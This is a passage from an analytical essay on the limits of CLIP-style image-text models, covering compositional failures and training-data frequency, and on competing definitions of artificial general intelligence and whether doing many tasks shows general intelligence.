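Frequent concepts might also be easier to recognize, or the training data might contain near-copies of the test pictures for popular subjects. Udandarao and colleagues checked for the effect of near-copies by removing the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on generated pictures and captions, with a different mix of concepts. Differences in difficulty are harder to rule out, because nobody changed the frequency of one concept while holding everything else fixed.

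They also collected pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. More than two-thirds of all the concepts studied were almost absent from the training sets, relative to the size of those sets.

Udandarao and colleagues say that this performance shouldn't count as zero-shot, a term they reserve for success on concepts absent from the model's training data. The disagreement is mostly about the word. OpenAI used it to mean a test without labelled examples of the task, and CLIP's scores are zero-shot in that sense. But a reader who took "zero-shot" to mean that CLIP works out unfamiliar categories from their names would be wrong in most cases. CLIP's range is wide because the captioned pictures on the internet cover many things.

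Other studies link the training data to CLIP's robustness, its ability to keep recognising objects when the style or setting changes. According to Udandarao and colleagues, one group traced this robustness to the diversity of the training pictures, and another found that accuracy rises with the similarity between training and test pictures. So when CLIP recognises a banana in a sketch as well as in a photograph, this is probably because its training data included sketches of bananas or something close to them.

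Combinations matter as well as single concepts. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often two words appear in the same caption compared with what chance would produce:

PMI = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If "broom" appears in one caption in 10,000 and "kitchen" in one in 100, they would appear together by chance in one caption in a million. If they actually appear together in one in 100,000, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 10 and the PMI is log 10. A pair that appears together less often than expected by chance has a negative PMI.

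Qu and Xie generated pictures for 200,000 pairs, each combining an ImageNet object with something else. A CLIP model was 14 points more accurate at naming the object in the 5% of pictures with the most usual pairings than in the 5% with the least usual. In a second test, they pasted a small picture of another object into real ImageNet photographs, and the gap between usual and unusual additions was 10 points. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs cut that gap to 1 point but made little difference on the generated pictures. Using a much larger model narrowed the gap on the generated pictures only from 14.8 points to 13.4.

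CLIP can handle some new combinations, however. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) describes retrieval tests with real photographs of objects that never appear together in a model's training data. A model's performance on these tests can be predicted from how often each object appeared separately in that data. A model trained on many images of dogs and many of pianos can therefore have some success with a dog beside a piano, even if no training image showed the two together. This generalisation is modest and concerns which objects are present, whereas the harder cases in Winoground and CompoSET depend on how the objects are arranged.

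### What one list of numbers can hold

Data can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP reduces each picture and each sentence to a single list of numbers. If the text encoder gave each word its own list and added the lists up, "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" would have the same total. The real encoder is more complicated and can represent some word order, but representing more than the sum does little to reduce its training loss.

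Delisle and Perona cite a theoretical argument that one shared space of this kind cannot preserve content, the attachment of properties to objects, spatial relations and negation all at once. The argument rests on assumptions modelled on CLIP's design. They didn't examine the inside of the models, so their own experiment can't confirm the cause, but it does show a related effect. When they kept the edit the same and lengthened the caption by describing more of the scene, most models lost two or three points. The text encoder could still read the longer captions in full, but each detail had a smaller share of the fixed-length list of numbers that represents the caption.

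The single list also makes CLIP useful for search, because a program can store it in advance. A model that examines the picture again for each question can look for the relevant detail, but it has to repeat that work for every picture and every question.

### Which failures later models have overcome

An early attempt to repair CLIP was to train it on near-miss captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned it with swapped captions and similar pictures in each batch to make NegCLIP, the model that later led UniBench's tests of relations. Its accuracy on ARO's relations rose from 63% to 81%, and its scores on ordinary tasks held up. When Hsieh and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own test, the most suitable training captions raised accuracy on swaps from 63% to 76%, but ordinary extra training on the same photographs alone raised it to 71%. On CompoSET, NegCLIP scored 7.0%, better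 than the 4.4% of the model it started from but still far below chance. The method helps, but much of NegCLIP's gain on ARO came from learning what the wrong captions looked like.

Models trained on more detailed captions have done somewhat better. DreamLIP, a model of moderate size, was trained on 30 million pictures with long descriptions written by another model. It scored 13.7% on CompoSET, almost level with the much larger SigLIP 2, and was the only one of the 22 models to beat chance on swapped colours, at 18.6%. Its performance also didn't drop when the captions got longer.

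Chat models don't have to compress a picture into one list of numbers before they see the question. Delisle and Perona tested three of them on 200 of their cases, asking each model to choose between two options. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 42.5%, about three times the best two-encoder result. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 13% and 12%. The order of the options affected the answers, so the researchers ran every question in both orders. Gemini chose the right picture 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came second. The comparison with the encoders is only approximate, because the chat models made choices while the encoders produced similarities. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so these figures probably understate what is now possible.

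Video is still difficult for some chat models. *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that humans scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on the parts of a test about combinations of things in videos, while the largest version of Qwen3-VL, a leading open model, scored between 0.64 and 0.84.

Swapped colours are therefore mainly a problem for models that compare two separate lists of numbers, since at least one chat model does far better on CompoSET. Other failures also occur outside CLIP. The image generators that Udandarao and colleagues tested also did worse on rare concepts. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, answered questions about unusual combinations less accurately and tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned things that often go together. Replacing the part that produces the answers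 doesn't remove a weakness that comes from the image encoder or the data.

### What CLIP cannot do by construction

Some limits would remain even if CLIP had perfect training data, because CLIP only scores how well a text fits a picture and carries nothing over from one calculation to the next.

CLIP therefore cannot produce text. It can rank existing captions, and a program could generate thousands of captions and use CLIP to pick the best, but the program would be writing them. For the same reason, CLIP cannot answer an open question about a photograph, though it can choose from a list of possible answers.

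CLIP cannot remember earlier inputs. If a user shows it the same face twice, the first calculation has no effect on the second. An image-search service that uses CLIP keeps a record of the pictures it has processed, but the record is in a database that another program reads.

CLIP cannot plan either. To plan, a system has to represent a goal, consider several actions and predict what each would lead to. CLIP can score how well a camera image matches "the cup is on the table", and a robot's software could use that score to check whether the task is done, but other parts of the software would have to choose the robot's movements.

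Finally, CLIP cannot learn during use, because its parameters stay fixed and its input has no place for examples. A user can give a chat model three labelled photographs of an unfamiliar machine part and ask about a fourth. With CLIP, the user has to fit a classifier outside the model, as in a linear probe, or fine-tune a new version. People in the pet-breed experiment improved a great deal after seeing one picture of each breed, whereas CLIP's answer for a given picture and set of labels doesn't depend on what it has processed before.

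## Choosing a definition of general intelligence and applying it

CLIP cannot write, remember, plan or learn during use, so hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent. Chat models are harder to judge because they do some of these things, and the answer can depend on the definition. The usual term, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), has no agreed meaning. The main definitions differ on which tasks count and whom, if anyone, a system has to match.

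### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence without reference to human beings. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they reached this wording after surveying some 70 earlier definitions.

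They then express the idea as a formula. An agent receives observations and rewards, and responds with actions. An environment supplies the observations and rewards, as a chess program might show the board and pay one point for a win. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent.
- E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
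- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. In an IQ test, for example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value, 58, would be marked wrong.

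Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 5, 10 and 20 bits and therefore weights of 1/32, 1/1,024 and about one in a million. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.000001. A crude learner that earned 0.3 in each of the two simpler ones would score about 0.0097, roughly ten thousand times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that records which action has earned reward after each observation and usually repeats it, because that program can learn something in almost any environment.

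Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program that describes an environment. That means checking all the shorter programs, some of which never stop running, and no general method can identify those in advance. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason the measure is incomputable. Researchers have tried to approximate the measure, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

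*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further objections. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the few below that almost completely determines the score. The score also depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter note that changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable machine. But K is an exponent in the formula, so even a 20-bit difference could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

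The definition is still useful for thinking about breadth, though it can't settle an argument about an actual chat model. It explains why excellence at one hard task counts for little. An agent's ability to learn also counts, because the agent starts in each environment without knowing which one it is.

### How well, and at how many tasks

Most later definitions measure systems against human performance. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine earlier accounts of AGI and concluded that performance and generality need to be measured separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

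Their scale of performance has six levels:

- Level 0: no AI
- Level 1, "Emerging": equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Level 2, "Competent": at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Level 3, "Expert": at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 4, "Exceptional": at least the 99th percentile
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than everyone

A system can be rated as narrow, on a clearly limited set of tasks, or as general, by the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks, which must include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated calculator software Level 0 as a narrow system. They rated the chat models of 2023 "Emerging AGI" overall, judging them competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They say that Level 2 best matches what most people have meant by AGI, so the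 "Emerging AGI" label does not claim that AGI in this sense had arrived.

From Level 2 upwards, models are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives a practical reason for such a standard: employers hire specialists for most jobs rather than people chosen at random.

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models already were AGI because they could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages and take on new tasks from a prompt. Morris and colleagues reply that generality is essential but that AGI also requires performance, so they don't count a model's generality as sufficient if it can write code or do mathematics but often gets it wrong. Their position is better because, with a low enough standard, almost any chat program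 would count as having an enormous range.

The weak point is the phrase "most tasks", because Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks. They also call their placements of systems approximate until there is a standard benchmark. A September 2025 revision still shows no general system at Level 2, but it does not cover the systems of late 2026.

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a much higher bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues think this corresponds roughly to their Level 4. They like its emphasis on results over inner workings, but object that some abilities people value, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. Laws or customs might also keep a system from doing a job it is capable of, so its ability would not produce economic value.

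The word "most" is also ambiguous. If software outperforms people at sixty of an economy's hundred kinds of task, and those sixty account for 30% of all wages, it passes the test by number of tasks but fails by share of wages. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that it probably doesn't, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

OpenAI's 2026 principles also put less weight on AGI and more on present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects to update its positions as it learns more. That is sensible for a company, but it makes the charter a poor standard for outsiders checking a claim.

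### Ten parts of human cognition

A definition can also list the mental abilities that jobs require instead of the jobs themselves. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, an early critic of the name "foundation model". The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of ability tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests. The theory divides human ability into broad abilities and many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains worth up to ten points each, so a score of 100 points, or 100%, means AGI.

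| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
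| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over its predecessor but none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. The tests in these areas are often easy for people. In one, the system must give the gist of a story after a delay, and in another it must remember a user's preferences and keep applying them without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged" because it is very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others.

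Each domain's score is capped at the level of a well-educated adult, so a system that reaches that level in mathematics gets ten points and earns nothing extra for research-level mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues set this cap because they want to describe the abilities of one well-educated person, not the combined expertise of all such people. They also caution that the score doesn't directly predict how much work a system will automate.

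The definition specifies tasks rather than a dataset, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This means a developer can't simply train a model on the answers, but two careful testers could arrive at different totals. The equal weights are also a choice, and someone who thinks reasoning matters more than rhythm could reasonably pick others.

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), does not use a single total score. It proposes ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed is worth ten points in the definition by Hendrycks and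 colleagues, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

They set out a procedure in three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school.
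3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

A system that did better than 620 of 1,000 people on the reasoning tasks would be at the 62nd percentile for reasoning. A system that falls below the median in even one faculty has, in their view, a significant weakness that will probably show in some real situations. One that beats the median in all ten faculties can match at least half the sample. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

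The result depends on the comparison group. Someone who remembers school algebra might rank high among adults in general but low among those who use algebra at work. A system with the same ability could therefore beat the median under this procedure and still fall short of Level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profiles only with hypothetical systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026), announcing the framework for Google in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, write that good tests were most lacking for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered outside researchers $200,000 in prizes to design such tests by April 2026. Until good tests exist, half of each profile would rest on weak evidence.

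Applying the framework also requires deciding what to test. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because users meet the whole system and companies often don't disclose its parts. They acknowledge that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it, much as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. GPT-5, for example, received a zero for storing memories, but a developer could attach a program that saves notes and returns them later. Whether the model or the program would then deserve the points depends on which of them the evaluator set out to judge.

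### What a gap should cost

When Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten domain scores, strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence. A system with no long-term memory has a bottleneck that excellent mathematics can't remove. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages

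AGI_p = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n )^(1/p)

where the *s* values are the domain scores and *p* controls how heavily gaps count. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which the lowest scores dominate. Since there is no obviously correct *p*, Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1.

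Suppose one system scores 90% in seven domains and 1% in the other three, while another scores 40% in all ten.

| Method | Seven domains at 90%, three at 1% | All ten domains at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 63.3 | 40 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 48.2 | 40 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 23.3 | 40 |
| *p* = −0.5 | 7.2 | 40 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 3.2 | 40 |
| Fourati's measure (average over *p*) | about 28 | 40 |

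The uneven system is well ahead by the ordinary average and well behind by Fourati's measure, although nothing about either system has changed. Applied to the published domain scores, his measure cuts GPT-4 from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (He works from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table.)

The idea is persuasive, but its scores depend too much on a technical setting to support fine comparisons. GPT-5 scored exactly zero in one domain, and the formula breaks down at zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny constant. With a floor of one percentage point instead, GPT-5's result would rise from 24 to about 36.

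A more basic difficulty is that neither method of averaging takes account of what else relies on a missing ability, which should affect how much the gap lowers the score. Fourati supports his approach partly by noting that severe imbalance in people usually goes with impairment. But a deaf adult who scores 95% in nine domains and zero in auditory processing may reason and learn as well as anyone, and she would get roughly 36 on Fourati's measure, compared with 85.5 on the ordinary average. A lack of memory storage limits nearly everything a person or a machine does over weeks, whereas a lack of hearing leaves much of the rest intact.

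### Is human ability general?

Every definition in the last three sub-sections treats people as the standard of generality, or at least of competence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, think this is a mistake. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they argue that evolution specialised people for the tasks that survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player in history, yet it isn't hard to write a computer program that plays far better than he does. On their account, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

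Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with the universal intelligence that Legg and Hutter defined. They hold that a human brain, given enough time, memory and data, could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time, memory or data, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

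Both sides can be right because they are talking about different things. Humans are specialised compared with all possible minds. But someone who wants to know whether a chat model has the range of an educated adult has little need to decide whether that range should be called "general". The criticism matters more as a warning that developers who aim only to copy human abilities may overlook useful things that humans can't do.

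Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions by the main fault they see in each. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent, because human cognition isn't general, and OpenAI's impossible to assess, because the list of valuable work keeps growing. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, along with one they attribute to Morris and colleagues, because no finite system can be good at everything. They base this last objection on the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method beats the others across every possible problem. The objection doesn't work against Morris and colleagues, who ask only for good performance on most non-physical tasks that people do, since people with finite brains already do those tasks.

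One proposed replacement for AGI is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and could also take on useful tasks that are beyond them. It would be measured by how quickly it learned new tasks. The researcher François Chollet similarly defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The main attraction of measuring adaptability is that no one has to test every task in advance. However, "important" needs as much explaining as "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter, and a tester still has to choose which new tasks to try.

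### Degrees of generality, and for which tasks

Another way to soften the problem is to stop asking for a yes or a no. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, take up the work of Morris and colleagues but replace its division into narrow and general systems with six grades:

- G.0: no task in any domain
- G.1: one specific task
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games
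- G.3: several domains that need different cognitive abilities
- G.4: most domains of human cognitive work
- G.5: all of them

They place AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a computer, rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on their separate scales for autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals. A single scale of "intelligence" would hide those differences, which a regulator might care a great deal about.

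The finer scale is useful, but G.3 is very broad. Any chat model that can translate, give advice and write code qualifies, however often it makes mistakes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word "mastery" for this grade, which seems generous for ChatGPT-3.5. The step to G.4 also raises again the question of how to count most domains of human cognition.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no definition can escape this question. On his account, a claim that system *A* is generally intelligent is undefined until someone states the set of possible tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score them, and how much computing power, memory and time the system may use. With those in place, generality is an expected score:

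G(A) = the average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

Here μ is the mix of tasks, Π is the score on one task and *B* is the budget of resources. Suppose a chat model scores 0.9 on office work and 0.2 on unfamiliar games, and the pass mark is 0.7. If nine tasks in ten are office work and the rest are games, the model averages 0.83 and passes. If half are games, it averages 0.55 and fails. People who disagree about whether this model is "general" may be assuming different mixes of tasks.

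Majumdar proves two further results that are less damaging than they sound. The first is that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn a system that qualifies as an AGI into one that doesn't. But if scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can't move the average by more than 0.01, so the risk is greatest for systems that barely pass. The second is that no computer program can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. Researchers can still draw a few thousand tasks from a stated mix and estimate how a particular system performs, with a margin of error, as good evaluations already do.

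His main point holds despite these reservations. "Most cognitive tasks", "most economically valuable work" and "anything important" each refer to a mixture of tasks that nobody has written down. The ten-domain definition comes closest to specifying its mixture, which is much of its value, even for people who would have chosen other domains.

### The definitions side by side

The table applies each definition to four kinds of system. "Estimate" marks a placement inferred from the definition's wording and earlier results, without a direct test. "No score" means no published measurement was available.

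| Definition | Pocket calculator | CLIP | Language models of 2023 | Strongest systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | very low, like Deep Blue (estimate) | very low (estimate) | no score | no score |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Level 0, narrow | narrow, level varies by task (estimate) | Level 1, "Emerging AGI" | no rating; Level 2 still empty in September 2025 |
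| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | no | no | no (estimate) | no score |
| Ten domains, ordinary average (Hendrycks and colleagues) | a few per cent at most (estimate) | a few per cent at most (estimate) | 27% (GPT-4) | no score; 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
| Ten domains, gaps penalised (Fourati) | near 0% (estimate) | near 0% (estimate) | 7% (GPT-4) | no score; 24% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
| Ten faculties against a human sample (Burnell and colleagues) | below the median in nearly all (estimate) | below the median in nearly all (estimate) | no score | no score |
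| Six grades of generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | G.1 (estimate) | G.2 (estimate) | G.3 (ChatGPT-3.5) | no grade; at least G.3 (estimate) |
| Superhuman adaptability (Goldfeder and colleagues) | no | no | no score | no score |

We can decide whether the calculator or CLIP is generally intelligent without choosing a definition. CLIP's grade is G.2 because all its tasks have the same structure, matching a picture to a text. Morris and colleagues don't rate CLIP, but the most similar system they rate is PaLI, a Google model that answers questions about pictures, which they put at Level 2 in the narrow column. CLIP might deserve that level for naming dog breeds, where it easily beat untrained people, but not for counting.

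The definitions disagree about language models. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only if performance on such tasks was the only test. It failed under the approaches of Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One researcher did all the scoring, so the details could change if someone else did it, but the table above gives independent reason to expect the same pattern. He also recommends asking who wrote a definition and what they stand to gain, which is reasonable because companies that sell these systems wrote several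 of the best-known ones.

The last column has the most gaps, although it concerns the systems people are now arguing about. The Hendrycks and colleagues project page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5. The index shows that models improved quickly after GPT-5, but it can't fill the empty cells because its scale compares models with each other and has no point that represents an educated adult.

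The same progress also might not raise the ten-domain score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so later gains there would add nothing. Of the 43 points it missed, 10 were for storing memories, 7 for speed, and 6 each for working memory, retrieval and vision. The score of late-2026 systems would depend mostly on how much they had improved in those five domains and on whether the testers counted memory that the harness supplies.

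## Whether doing many tasks is evidence of general intelligence

The step from a model's many uses to its general intelligence is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model serves many tasks.
2. Serving many tasks takes general ability.
3. So the model is generally intelligent.

The argument that a foundation model is generally intelligent because it serves many tasks works only if "serving many tasks" means the same thing throughout, and often it doesn't. People show that a model serves many tasks by counting the products developers have built on it. But they accept that serving many tasks shows general intelligence because they picture a person who can do many jobs herself.

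### Reuse

A processor chip serves more tasks than any AI model. The same chip can run payroll software, edit a film and compute CLIP's similarities. Software for banks, games and weather forecasts can all call the same sorting function from a programming language's standard library, and that function can only sort lists. Nobody thinks a chip or a sorting function is intelligent, so the second premise is false if "serving many tasks" means reuse.

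*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus and Davis, 2023) gives two more examples of technologies that turned out to be useful for things their designers hadn't planned, without becoming generally intelligent. Engineers developed graphics processors for video games, and other people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers, and people now also use it widely for shopping.

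Wide reuse is good evidence that what a model learned in pretraining is useful for many tasks, but weak evidence about what the model can do alone. Unlike a chip, which starts out empty, a pretrained model contains knowledge, as BERT's results showed. But an encyclopedia also contains knowledge that helps with thousands of tasks, and its readers do those tasks.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a related point about computers in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Alan Turing's universal machine can do whatever any other computing machine does if someone gives it a description of that machine. One could then say that the intelligence is in the description. An adapted system likewise owes part of its ability to what people added, which is why *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends that claims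 about capability specify the whole deployed system.

Even people who think AGI has arrived don't base that claim on one model being adapted to many tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold that a model trained on several tasks at once is still narrow, because it stays within the tasks its engineers had in mind. A family of models fine-tuned separately for different tasks has even less claim to generality, so adapting a foundation model to many tasks does not show that it is generally intelligent.

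### Versatility and the claim that AGI arrived with language

The second premise is much more plausible when one unchanged model performs all the tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig contrast the chat models of 2023 with MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that dealt only with bacterial infections. Users could ask the chat models to do things nobody had planned for, such as finding "equiantonyms", defined in the prompt as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the most weight to this ability to take on a task from a description.

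They compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose, unlike earlier machines. On this view, later language models will improve on those of 2023 as later computers improved on ENIAC, but the 2023 models were already general, as ENIAC was. Agüera y Arcas repeats the point in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Like Morris and colleagues, he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely write a coherent sentence.

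The separation is useful, but the ENIAC comparison supports less than it seems to. ENIAC was general because people could write a program for any calculation, and modern chips are general for the same reason. A language model also lets the user describe a task and leave the method to the model. That is a big addition, but Morris and colleagues' requirement of performance as well as range still applies.

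Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the models were competent at nearly any information task that people can pose in words and score. Marcus and Davis replied that the models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, stick to the facts in a biography or cross-examine a hostile witness. Some of this is out of date, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics. Marcus and Davis also argued that if language models were AGI, engineers would use them for everything, including robotics and game playing. That argument is weak, because people are the standard example of general intelligence and they use specialised tools such as calculators.

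Agüera y Arcas has since suggested to Musser that language in particular should lead to general ability because it is an "AGI-complete" task. The term comes from computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class if a good method for solving it would also solve everything else in the class. Predicting the next word of any text requires grammar, facts, arithmetic, and some idea of what a character in a story is likely to do. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

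The argument would be strong if models predicted all text perfectly, but real models don't. They might improve on all subjects together, or they might do very well on common subjects and badly on rare ones. So the argument gives a reason to expect breadth from language models, but tests are still needed to measure how broad a particular model is.

Some knowledge is also never written down. In the discussion of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives the example of judges, who sometimes decide cases partly on policy or politics but give only the legal reasons in their written opinions. Language models trained on those opinions therefore decide cases more like law students than like judges. Another participant answered that this is ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right in this case, though a model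 that lacks the knowledge still can't do the task.

Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, citing its success on new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) contrasts this with François Chollet's view that tests measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Suppose two models pass the same 200 tasks, but one was prepared for all 200 and the other for only 20. The models are equally versatile, but only the second gives us much reason to expect success on a new task.

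### Judging a model as we judge people

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, all at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that by reasonable standards current language models are generally intelligent. In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, they say that we infer other people's understanding from how they talk, act and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and that no single test settles it. They want machines judged by the same standard.

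The San Diego group defines general intelligence as enough breadth and depth, meaning ability in several domains and strong performance in each. They set no exact threshold and rely on clear cases, such as people, who have it, and calculators, which don't. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges talk by text and try to tell a machine from a person. In a test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real people. The second tier is expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. The group places current models on the second tier and doesn't think general intelligence requires the third.

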